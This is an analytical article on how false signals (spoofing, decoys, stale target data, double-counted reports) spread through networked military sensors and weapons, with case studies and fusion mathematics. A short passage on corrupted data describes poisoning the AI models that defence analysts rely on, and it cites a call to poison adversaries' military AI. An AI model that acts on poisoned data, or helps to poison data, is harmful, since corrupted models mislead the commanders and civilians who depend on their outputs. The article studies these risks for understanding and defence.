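# How a false signal can spread through networked military systems and escalate a conflict

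## How sensors, commanders and weapons are linked

A networked battlespace is an area of operations in which sensors, commanders and weapons share data over common links. They may operate on land, at sea, in the air, in space or in the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies that radars, radios and jammers use. Military planners call each of these settings a domain, and usually count cyberspace as one too. Armed forces build such networks for speed. A radar on one ship detects an aircraft, a commander on another ship sees it seconds later, and a third unit can fire at it. Wrong reports travel over the links as fast as right ones, and some analysts fear that a single wrong report could escalate a conflict between two states without either having decided to do so. The seriousness of this risk depends first on what the links carry and on who or what acts on it.

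*Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a 2021 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, divides a battle network into five elements: sensors, communications, processing, decision and effects (mostly weapons). Militaries once used scouts, couriers and flags for part of this work. In the Battle of Britain, according to Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), the defenders tracked German bombers by radar and passed the information on by voice, which was difficult and slow. Aircraft then got faster, and the first digital links had appeared by the late 1950s.

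### From radar echo to missile

Suppose an aircraft flies towards a group of warships. A radar on one of them sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, which the ship's computers use to work out the aircraft's distance, direction and motion. Operators choose where and how the radar searches, but detection is automatic.

Once several echoes fit together, the combat system opens a track, a numbered record of one detected object's position, course and presumed identity. Software updates the track as new echoes arrive. Operators can correct it, merge two tracks that turn out to be one aircraft, or drop one that turns out to be a flock of birds. Once the track exists, nearly everyone who deals with the aircraft works from it.

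The track then goes out over a data link, a radio or cable connection that carries messages in a standard format. The best-known link in US and NATO forces is Link 16, a jam-resistant radio network that divides each second into 128 time slots. Each unit transmits in its own slots and listens in the others. According to ADBR's *Tactical Data Link 16*, the cycle repeats every 12 seconds, giving 1,536 slots of about 7.8 milliseconds each, and an aircraft's track travels as a message labelled J3.2. Separate groups of slots serve surveillance, electronic warfare, weapons coordination and air control, according to *Link-16 Data Exchange*, a US Navy training text. The radio signal reaches only units in line of sight, but gateways can send the same messages far over the horizon through satellite links or internet-protocol networks. Planners assign the slots in advance, and units then send routine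 reports automatically.

Northrop Grumman describes the traffic on such links as information *processed* from radar, sonar, electronic warfare and visual observation. A ship that receives a track ordinarily gets conclusions, such as a position, a course and a label, without the sensor data behind them, so its crew cannot check a false track against the original evidence.

Each receiving unit's computer adds the track to its display. Linked units that work from the same tracks and other data have a common operating picture. Software draws this picture, and people resolve conflicts in it, such as two ships identifying the same aircraft differently.

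Identifying an aircraft requires both machine evidence and human judgement. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system queries the aircraft's transponder and waits for a coded reply. Friendly aircraft with Link 16 also report their own position and identity. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't reply, so silence is only weak evidence of an enemy. The watch team considers this evidence alongside flight plans and the aircraft's behaviour, then gives the aircraft a label such as "friendly" or "unknown". A commander then decides whether to fire, usually with software that ranks threats and calculates whether a missile can reach them. After launch, guidance is largely automatic.

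This chain failed shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, when the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea. One jet went down after its crew ejected, and the second missile passed a plane-length or two behind the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's 152-page investigation. Link 16 had suffered regular outages for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The carrier group had left faults in the IFF system largely unaddressed. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, the two jets were labelled "unknown", and the strike group's staff had identified one of them as an anti-ship cruise missile. The investigators blamed, among other things, "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

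The network also carried the correction. At 11:25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on the supposed missile, and a voice said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Navy's summary, from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, emphasizes human failings: too little joint training, too little cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning crew members who challenge a bad decision. Faulty equipment left a gap in the evidence, and tired people assumed what they expected to be true, so it would be a stretch to call this a failure of automation.

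### What the domains supply to one another

Forces link their sensors because no single sensor covers everything. According to CSIS, ground sensors see only a small area. Aircraft see much more, but weather, endurance and enemy air defences limit them. Radar satellites avoid most of those limits, but a satellite in low orbit keeps moving, so covering one place continuously takes a large constellation.

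Satellites supply images and use infrared sensors to warn of missile launches. They also relay messages and broadcast the position and time signals that drones, missiles and many radios rely on. Drones supply close-up video for hours at a time, but most depend on an unbroken link to an operator. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande note in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS analysis, that most drones fall or drift off course if electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts that link.

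Air defence units supply tracks to other forces as well as to each other. An article in South Asian Voices, a Stimson Center publication, describes Indian air defence networks that send live tracking and radar data to aircraft and ground units to help coordinate strikes. Electronic warfare is the use of the electromagnetic spectrum to listen, jam and deceive. Any radar can give away its position when it transmits, so electronic warfare units can locate enemy emitters and pass the locations on. They can also jam an opponent's links, or spoof them by sending a counterfeit signal that a receiver accepts as real.

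Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, is probably the clearest working example of a single system that links sensors, commanders and weapons. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map. According to Bondar and Mande, it now takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors, electronic warfare units, allied intelligence and civilians, who submit reports through a chatbot. An emitter location from one source, whether right or wrong, can become a drone's search area and then a target on an artillery commander's screen.

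### Who decides to fire

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines the categories US policy uses to sort weapons by the operator's role. In a semi-autonomous or "human in the loop" system, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This includes guided missiles that home in on their targets by themselves after launch, because a person chose the target. In a supervised or "human on the loop" system, the weapon selects and engages targets, and the operator can monitor and halt it. In a fully autonomous or "human out of the loop" system, the weapon needs no further human intervention once someone has activated it.

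Some systems need an operator's approval to fire, while others fire unless the operator stops them. If the operator is distracted or doubtful and does nothing, only the second kind fires.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although many people believe it does. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

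Many of the systems that matter most for false signals only make recommendations. They sort sensor data, flag likely targets and suggest which to strike first, and a person makes the decision. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover many of the systems that shape a commander's view. Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs force, because they argue that the lethal decision increasingly happens there. Their proposal would still leave out software that only recommends, though a bad recommendation can mislead the person whose approval is supposed to be the safeguard. On the Gettysburg, for example, people were involved at every step of the decision but were looking at the wrong label.

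### How far the networks have come by late 2026

The United States has the most ambitious plans and the most candid public record of their shortcomings. In 2019 the Pentagon launched Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) to connect the services' systems across all domains and with allies. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide investment or track progress, and that the services were pursuing their own projects largely in isolation. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now mostly regard the original slogan, connecting every sensor to every shooter, as unrealistic and unhelpful. Operations centres still rely heavily on what the Pentagon calls "swivel chair" work, in which analysts read data from one system and type it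 into another. This is slow and presumably adds typing errors, but it also puts a person between one system and the next.

In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, a formal programme and in effect the backbone of CJADC2, although Bondar and Mande report that each service is still building its own system on top of it or beside it. The Army has fielded C2 Fix, an interim set of radios, antennas and handheld devices, to three divisions and part of a fourth. Most of its full replacement, Next Generation Command and Control, has yet to be fielded. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) gives a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but no detailed schedule. It lists the system's common operating picture as in development. An Army evaluation of a test in early 2026 was favourable but left simulated denied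 and degraded conditions, in which a false signal would be hardest to check, as a focus for later tests.

A separate US Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, is still mostly a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target date of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability.

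NATO members have shared tracks over Link 16 for decades. Northrop Grumman expected nearly 5,000 platforms to be equipped with it by 2015. In March 2025, NATO's communications agency bought a version of Maven for use at headquarters level. China's military set up an Information Support Force in April 2024 to run its networks, but outsiders have little evidence of how well those networks perform.

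The record on India and Pakistan consists largely of official claims and outside commentary. India says that Akashteer, its automated air defence network, stopped incoming Pakistani drones during the May 2025 conflict. It also plans 52 AI-based satellites over five years, according to the same South Asian Voices article. Pakistan's air force opened a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020. Sahar Khan's commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, describes an exercise in networked operations that the air force completed in February 2026. The exercise combined cyber, space and electromagnetic activity with crewed aircraft and strike drones. China has offered Pakistan early-warning aircraft and a new air defence missile.

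The fully connected battlefield does not exist yet, which limits how far a false report can travel without a person handling it. But local networks are dense and in daily use, and Link 16 and IFF, with nothing newer, were enough for the failure aboard the Gettysburg to occur.

### The worry, and the steps inside it

Saima Afzal, a researcher on South Asian security, wrote in Asia Times in 2026 that when satellites, drones, air defences and electronic warfare systems are interconnected, "a single false signal can propagate across domains", and a tactical misreading can quickly take on strategic significance. A conflict might then escalate without anyone having chosen it, because the systems interact faster than human judgement can follow.

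Afzal's argument rests on speed and scale. Indian officials claimed about 94 percent accuracy for a targeting system that combined live drone, radar and satellite data with 20 years of stored intelligence. It is unclear what they counted as accurate. If the figure means that 6 targets in 100 are wrong, 300 strikes would include 18 mistakes. One mistake might be enough to escalate a conflict in a region where the same missiles and radars may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Afzal describes this as a possibility and documents no case in which a false signal spread through a network and caused escalation. She credits restraint, backchannels and outside mediation with containing the 2025 conflict.

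For the possibility to become an event, several things have to happen in turn. They are not independent, since haste makes most of them likelier at once, but each can be tested against its own evidence:

1. A wrong report enters the network, through deception, a fault or an honest mistake, and gets past the first people who could catch it.
2. It gains credibility as it travels, for example because commanders take repeats of one report for separate confirmations (double counting).
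3. The network spreads the error faster than its other sensors correct it.
4. Someone reads a local event as a strategic threat, such as the start of an attack on nuclear forces.
5. Automated systems on the two sides react to each other before people can step in.
6. Whatever kept earlier false alarms from turning into wars fails this time.

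## What counts as a false signal

A false signal is a report, or the absence of one, that causes a system or its users to misjudge what is there, where it is or whose it is. Faults and honest mistakes count as well as deliberate deception, because the person reading the screen often cannot tell them apart. *Stars and Signals* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by two US Army War College faculty members, says that when equipment fails unpredictably under electronic attack, its operators cannot easily distinguish a malfunction from user error or enemy interference. Old records also count, because a ten-year-old entry in a target database can mislead a commander as badly as a radar echo from seconds ago.

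### How reports go wrong

The simplest error is a ghost, a contact that matches no real object. In 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, tracking screens showed ships with names such as Jersey Devil 404, Opium Cargo and Dead Wallet Crew around the Strait of Hormuz. The data came from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), in which ships broadcast their own name, position and course, and the system does not check what they send. Many of the tracks were erratic and clearly false, according to Seatrade Maritime's *The rise of AIS 'trolling' in the Strait of Hormuz*, and it was unclear who was behind them or why.

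In a misclassification, the object is real but has the wrong label. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, staff officers mistook an F/A-18 for an anti-ship cruise missile. In 2003, an American Patriot battery mistook a British jet for a missile.

A misassociation attaches true data to the wrong object. Gulf News' *Ghost ships, spoofing tactics test US in Strait of Hormuz* describes how some Iran-linked ships broadcast "zombie" IDs, which mimic those of other vessels, so a real ship appears on the screen under a real identity that belongs to another. This can also happen by accident, as it apparently did in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes connected a military transponder code with an Iranian airliner.

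A false signal can come from data that was once correct but is now out of date. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. They reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children, according to a letter to the Pentagon released by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The building had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard until some time between 2013 and 2016, when it was fenced off from the base and became a school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts that the US Defense Intelligence Agency still had it coded as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command used the agency's data to draw up the target coordinates, according to The New York Times (2026). An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and left a note, but the people planning the strike never saw it. The United States had not publicly accepted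 responsibility by September 2026, so most of these details come from officials who spoke to reporters.

A deliberate fake can take any of these forms, because its defining feature is the intent to mislead. Édouard Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, describes a small example in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026). In January 2025, his unit did not know whether a certain trench was still in Ukrainian hands. He pretended to be in it and radioed for help, knowing that Russian troops were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to search the trench, apparently with a prisoner. By searching for him, the Russians revealed that they held the position.

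A missing signal can also mislead. Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026) reports that on 21 April 2026 the maritime data firm Windward identified 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, of which only 74 were transmitting AIS. Anyone who assumed that no AIS signal meant no ship would have missed three-quarters of them. Satellite images also showed seven supertankers off Iran's coast that had left no digital trace. People can also make the opposite mistake and take a missing signal as a sign of hostility, for example when a friendly jet's transponder fails to answer.

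### Correct reports and mistaken intentions

On 3 February 2026 a ship entering the Strait of Hormuz received a radio call telling it to stop its engines and prepare for boarding. Two small boats with mounted weapons then approached several times, once coming within 50 feet. The ship kept going. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues security warnings to merchant shipping, reported the incident as a "suspicious approach" (JMIC, 2026).

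The ship's crew made an accurate report. They knew what the boats were, where they were and that they carried guns. They did not know whether the people on board meant to seize the ship, frighten its crew or see how it would respond, and better radar could not have shown them. If the crew had guessed wrong, they would have misjudged an intention, which the definition of a false signal does not cover.

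Mistakes about what an object is and mistakes about what the other side intends need different remedies. Another sensor can show that a contact doesn't exist or has been mislabelled. To learn the other side's intentions, a commander needs a radio conversation, a hotline, or knowledge of how that navy usually behaves, for example. The two mistakes often occur together, because people who mislabel an object also misjudge the intention behind it. An aircraft returning to its carrier may follow much the same path as a missile flying at the carrier, and anyone who mistakes the aircraft for a missile has no reason to ask what the pilot wants.

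### Why good detectors are mostly wrong about rare threats

Suppose a network tracks 10,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile. A detector catches 94 percent of the hostile ones and raises a false alarm on 6 percent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 9 true alarms (94 percent of 10) and about 599 false ones (6 percent of 9,990), so only about one in 65 of its alarms is real.

Nothing is wrong with the detector. Harmless contacts outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1, and a small share of a very large group is still a lot of contacts. The proportion of hostile contacts before anyone looks at the evidence is the base rate, and the value of an alarm depends heavily on it:

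| Hostile contacts among 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 599 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 94 | 594 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 540 | 64% |

The strength of the evidence itself is its likelihood ratio: how many times more often the alarm sounds for a hostile contact than for a harmless one. Here it is 94 divided by 6, or about 15.7. To find the odds that a contact is hostile, multiply the odds before the alarm by the likelihood ratio:

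odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1 / 999) × 15.7 ≈ 1 / 64

The alarm has raised the odds that the contact is a threat by a factor of nearly 16, but the contact is still almost certainly harmless. Even odds would require a likelihood ratio of 999, which at the same detection rate means fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 harmless contacts.

Competent crews do not judge an alarm in isolation. They first use flight plans, shipping lanes and valid transponder replies to rule out most harmless contacts, so real attacks make up a larger share of those that remain. This is one reason navies do not fire at hundreds of airliners a year. Crews can also set the detector to sound less often, but they will then miss more real attacks, and someone defending a ship may reasonably prefer 600 false alarms to one missed missile. The arithmetic shows only how much evidence an alarm provides by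 itself, but that is enough to justify a second look when there is time.

In a crisis, a crew that believes a war has begun will treat an alarm as if it came from the bottom row of the table. They are right to do so if the attack is real, but if they are wrong about the war, the same alarm from the same equipment is only about a fortieth as likely to be real as they think.

AIS silence also has a likelihood ratio. Where there is no ship, AIS is always silent unless someone is faking a signal. Off Bandar Abbas in April, a ship that was present was silent about 75 percent of the time. Silence was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely with no ship there as with one (100 divided by 75), which made it almost useless as evidence that the water was empty. In a place where 95 percent of ships transmit, the ratio would be 20 (100 divided by 5). An operator who moves from such a place to Bandar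 Abbas needs to know that the same blank screen is now much weaker evidence that no ship is there.

### What the 94 percent measured

The 94 percent accuracy figure that Afzal cited in Asia Times comes from a briefing that Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni gave in New Delhi on 6 October 2025. Sahni was in charge of the Indian Army's information systems during the conflict with Pakistan that May.

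Sahni described a model built on 26 years of records of Pakistani radio emissions, with notes on where each piece of equipment had moved and which unit it served. In The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, he says that this model and live data together achieved 94 percent accuracy and let the army "pinpoint where a particular machine, such as a gun or missile unit, would be". ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* has the same words. His claim is about locating equipment that the army already knew about, not about telling hostile objects from harmless ones.

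Other accounts of the briefing differ. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) quotes him as claiming "over 90 per cent accuracy" for tracking the adversary's sensors. ANI's *AI effectiveness showcased during Op Sindoor* (2025) does not mention an accuracy figure. The claim then grew as other outlets repeated it. Another Tribune headline, *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, presented the figure as a hit rate. The Defense Post's *AI Gives India 94% Precision Edge in Operation Sindoor* presented it as accuracy in "identifying and targeting". In Afzal's article, the 26 years of data became 20, and the remaining 6 percent became targets that the system might misidentify.

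None of these accounts gives the number of predictions, how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, or who checked. A location that is right to within 100 metres may be good enough for artillery, while one that is right to within five kilometres is little more than a place to start searching. The percentage itself could mean at least three things:

- Of the locations the system gave, 94 percent were right. Then 6 in 100 were wrong, as Afzal assumes, and the base rate is already included.
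- Of the guns and missile units actually present, the system found 94 percent. This is a detection rate, and it leaves open how many empty fields the system also marked.
- Of all the system's judgements, 94 percent were right, including the easy ones about places with nothing in them. Such a score is nearly meaningless for rare threats. With 10 hostile contacts among 10,000, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9 percent accurate.

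Sahni's wording fits the first reading best, though not conclusively. A detection rate of 94 percent would not imply a false-alarm rate of 6 percent either, since the two need not add up to 100. The figure can't show how many Indian strikes went wrong, or that few did. Sahni also said that people stayed involved in the decisions throughout, which is relevant to the safety of the whole process but doesn't clarify the number.

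### What deception does to the picture

Deception makes all this harder because the deceiver can choose an error that the victim is likely to believe. Deception long predates digital networks. When Soviet bombers attacked Helsinki in February 1944, the Finns kept the city dark and lit decoy fires outside it. Small Wars Journal reports that this, along with radar-guided anti-aircraft fire, helped keep all but a few hundred of the 16,500 bombs away from the city. A false position in a shared system can mislead everyone who receives it, whereas the decoy fires misled only the crews who could see them.

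**Satellite navigation.** Spoofing of satellite navigation has been intense in the Gulf. JMIC's advisory of 11 March 2026 cites more than 600 disruptions within 24 hours, including shifted positions and strange AIS data, with effects on several hundred ships and other maritime assets. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens*, the navigation researcher Todd Humphreys explains that an experienced crew usually notices when its instruments place the ship on land, and can go back to binoculars and radar. But the ship's AIS beacon takes its position from the same spoofed receiver, so it broadcasts a false track to everyone nearby even if the crew has recognized the spoofing.

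When a ship's reported position is false, observers see a ship where there is none and nothing at its true position, where another ship might run into it. Other instruments on board may be of little help. According to Steamship Mutual's *GNSS interference*, interference in May 2025 affected equipment including the electronic chart, the radar plotting aid, AIS and the distress system, because all four drew on satellite positions.

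Some false positions are easy to reject. *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that in May 2026 about 120 vessels appeared in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently moving at nearly 50 knots while staying in the same place. A simple rule rejecting ship positions on land would remove them all. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) described more troubling false tracks two months earlier, which showed vessels off the United Arab Emirates sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts at the tracking company MarineTraffic noticed that the lines were too regular for normal navigation, but each position was plausible on its own. A naval officer who saw only a few minutes of such a track might well have believed it.

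The number of false reports can also fall while their share of all reports rises, which makes each report less reliable. Before the war, there were 45 to 78 faked tanker voyages a month in the Gulf, about 45 percent of all reported port calls, according to marine insurers' figures in IUMI's *A new level of spoofed calls in Persian Gulf*. The number fell to six in March 2026, when traffic nearly stopped, and has since recovered only to between 20 and 26 a month. The fake share has still risen to 57 percent because genuine calls have fallen even further.

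Much of the harm falls on civilians. Chatham House's *Conflict in the Strait of Hormuz is spilling into the Indian Ocean* (2026) warns that scrambled AIS signals raise the risk of accidents while search and rescue is already stretched. Interference from the war in Ukraine has spread to civil aviation in Europe. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* notes that automated compliance systems may misread false positions, which can cause legal trouble. Some civilians have responded with deception. After Iran said it would let Chinese ships through the strait, a Liberian-flagged bulk carrier used its destination field to announce a Chinese owner and crew. This is understandable, but it makes other ships' honest claims to be Chinese less believable.

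A warship may mistake a civilian vessel with a false position or identity for a threat. In March, JMIC advised merchant ships in the Eastern Mediterranean to stay 30 nautical miles from all naval units because of what it called a high risk of misidentification.

**Decoys.** A decoy is a real object designed to be misidentified. Since 2024, Russia has mixed cheap unarmed drones into its attacks on Ukraine. Their radar signatures are close enough to those of armed drones that defenders treat them as threats. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of some swarms, which means the defender's screen showed twice as many threats as there were. The defender must either fire missiles at decoys or risk ignoring an armed drone. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. If a decoy's radar signature matches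 an armed drone's perfectly, the likelihood ratio for the radar falls to 1, and the radar can no longer help to tell them apart.

Maurin wants deception aimed at the whole automated chain that detects and classifies targets, not just at the enemy commander. He calls its effect on automated classifiers his "proposal, not an observed result"; at Pokrovsk, he observed two people reacting to a radio call. He also runs a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He concedes that a classifier trained on confirmed examples will learn to recognise a known fake, in which case the decoy may do no more than give a brief advantage or take up some of the analysts' time.

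**Corrupted data.** Spoofing and decoys falsify particular observations, whereas corrupting the data behind an AI system could distort how it interprets accurate ones, and could go on doing so until someone finds the cause. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the spread of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a military strategy in its own right, with serious implications for civilian data. They note that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting AI systems to support military decisions. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says that adversaries are already poisoning models that defence analysts use to tell real material from fake. Its evidence comes from civilian research on widely used models, and it admits that nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem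 in its own systems. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) urges the United States to poison the data behind its adversaries' military AI.

A cruder method is to bury true reports under false ones. Military planners now depend on social media and online news to follow events, and an article in War on the Rocks warns that AI-generated material is swamping these sources. If posts about an explosion become nearly as common when nothing has exploded as when something has, their likelihood ratio approaches 1, and even a true post provides almost no evidence of an explosion. In August 2026, a US special operations leader argued that AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). An experienced official's judgement deserves some weight, but there is much less public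 evidence of corrupted data in military systems than of spoofing.

### Does AI recognition reduce the errors or change them?

AI can examine far more images than people can, and without tiring, so it probably has some benefit. The few measured results are less favorable. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Air Force Times cites from a 2024 Bloomberg report. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are old for AI and probably understate what current systems can do. A Ukrainian drone maker told the same outlet that automatic targeting picks up less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Camouflage mostly causes missed detections, in which the software reports nothing where something is hidden.

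None of these numbers is the false-alarm rate per harmless object required for the base-rate calculation, so they do not show whether AI has lowered the total number of false signals. There is better evidence that AI changes which errors get through.

Minab is the most instructive case, although in March officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause of the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explained that military AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site already on file. Image recognition does little to correct an outdated record unless someone uses it to check the site again. By September, American media were reporting that Pentagon investigators had named excessive reliance on AI among the causes, alongside poor intelligence and outdated images. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026),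 a Chinese summary of those reports, says some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

These accounts are compatible. People created the false record years earlier, and some of their successors relaxed because they thought a machine was checking it. People may also have overridden warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources say that repeated prompts to re-verify old intelligence were bypassed. If they were, better recognition software would have saved the school only if someone had also acted on its output.

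Generative AI, which writes summaries and suggests plans, may add a less familiar kind of error that is harder to check. When a classifier labels a truck as a missile launcher, an analyst can in principle look at the truck, and engineers can retrain the model. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that trust based on a system's reliability does not carry over easily to language models used for intelligence analysis and planning. A summary may combine a hundred reports, some of them outdated or fake, so a reader who doubts its conclusion has no single object to inspect.

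The number of errors also depends on how many targets a system proposes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A system that halves the error rate but proposes ten times as many targets still produces five times as many errors, and it leaves people less time to examine each target.

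## How one mistaken report comes to look like several

A commander who receives an alarm about a rare threat has good reason to look for a second report before acting. If another radar crew independently detects the same missile, the alarm is much more likely to be real. But on a network it can be hard to tell whether a second report is independent. It may be the first report arriving by a longer route, in which case treating it as new evidence counts the same observation twice.

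### How a report confirms itself

Suppose that two ships, A and B, exchange estimates of whether a contact is hostile. Before anyone reports anything, the odds are 1 to 999. A's crew then reports a threat. Such a report is 20 times as likely for a hostile contact as for a harmless one (its likelihood ratio), so the odds rise to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2 percent. The error then takes three steps:

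1. A sends its report to B. B's radar cannot see the contact, so B's crew adopts A's figure.
2. B combines everything it has into a fused estimate and sends it out under its own name.
3. A receives this estimate, takes it for B's own finding and multiplies its odds by 20 again. They are now 400 to 999, or 29 percent.

If the ships keep exchanging estimates without anyone looking at the contact a second time, the error grows faster, because each ship combines its own estimate with the other's inflated one. A's estimate now counts the original report twice. B combines that estimate with the copy it already holds, so it counts the report three times and puts the probability at 89 percent. B sends the result back to A, which then counts the report five times and puts the probability at 99.97 percent. These two round trips could take less than a minute on a data link.

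| Reports received | Probability of a threat if the reports are independent | Probability if they all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 2% |
| 3 | 89% | 2% |

The middle column is correct when the reports really are independent, meaning that for a given kind of contact, one crew's mistake makes another crew's mistake no more likely. The general rule covers both columns:

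odds after two reports = odds before × ratio of the first report × ratio of the second, given the first

A copy of the first report would have arrived whatever the contact was, so its ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence. In practice, many second reports have ratios between 1 and 20, and the exact value is difficult to work out.

### Positions that seem to get more accurate

The same thing happens to estimates of where an object is. Tracking software stores each position with a variance, the square of its typical error. If two estimates are independent, the standard way to combine them gives more weight to the one with the smaller variance:

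1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

x = P (x₁/P₁ + x₂/P₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two position estimates, P₁ and P₂ are their variances, and x and P are the combined position and its variance. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, the position correctly stays the same, but the variance halves. Combining n identical copies reduces the variance to 1/n of its true value.

If a track has a typical error of 400 metres and the software fuses 16 copies of it, the stated error falls to 100 metres (400 divided by the square root of 16), while the real error is still 400. This can make the mistake harder to correct, because tracking software commonly won't match a new report to a track if the two are more than about three typical errors apart. If a better sensor then places the object 1,000 metres from the track, the gap is 2.5 typical errors based on the real error, and the software would accept the correction.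 Based on the stated error, the gap is 10 typical errors, and the software may discard the better report or open a second track for an object that doesn't exist.

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a remedy in 1997, called covariance intersection. It is meant for cases in which nobody knows how far two estimates share their errors. In place of single variances it uses covariance matrices, which also record how errors in different directions go together:

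P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P [ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually picks the value that makes P smallest. The two weights, ω and 1 − ω, add up to 1, which prevents double counting. If both inputs are the same, then P⁻¹ = (ω + 1 − ω)P₁⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ and x = x₁, so the position and its stated error don't change, however many times the copy arrives. More generally, if neither input understates its own error, the result won't either, whatever information they share.

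Covariance intersection is less precise than ordinary fusion when reports are independent, because it treats them as cautiously as repeated ones. Suppose two radars look at a ship from directions at right angles, and each measures distance to within 50 metres but is off by as much as 500 metres sideways. Covariance intersection combines their reports into a position good to about 70 metres in both directions. This is a large gain, but if the radars were independent, ordinary fusion would correctly have given 50. If two independent sensors each have an error of 400 metres in every direction, covariance intersection leaves the error at 400, while ordinary fusion would correctly reduce it to 283.

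The loss is worse for yes-or-no questions. The equivalent rule raises each likelihood ratio to a power, with the powers adding up to 1, so three reports that each have a ratio of 20 have a combined ratio of 20. This is correct if the three are copies of one report. But if three crews independently report a missile, the rule puts the probability that it is real at 2 percent when it should be 89 percent, an error that nobody responsible for defending a ship would accept.

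Covariance intersection also cannot remove a bias. If a ship's satellite receiver has accepted a spoofed position two kilometres from the true one, every track that the ship places relative to itself may be wrong by two kilometres. The ship's reports will still agree with each other, and combining them will give the same wrong position. The method also assumes that both inputs describe the same object and that neither understates its error. A spoofed position with a stated error of ten metres fails the second condition.

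### Labels that show where a report came from

Since caution has such large drawbacks, it would be better to know which reports are copies. The simplest method is for each ship to keep a record of what it has sent. When B's estimate arrives, A divides out the factor of 20 that it contributed and is left with whatever B added, which in this case is nothing.

This works only while there is one path between any two ships. Suppose a third ship, C, joins, and A reports to B, B to C, and C to A. The message that reaches A now comes under C's name. A has never told C anything, so it divides nothing out and counts its own report again. Copies can also multiply without a loop. If A reports to both B and C, and both pass the news on to a fourth ship, that ship receives two messages from two senders about one observation.

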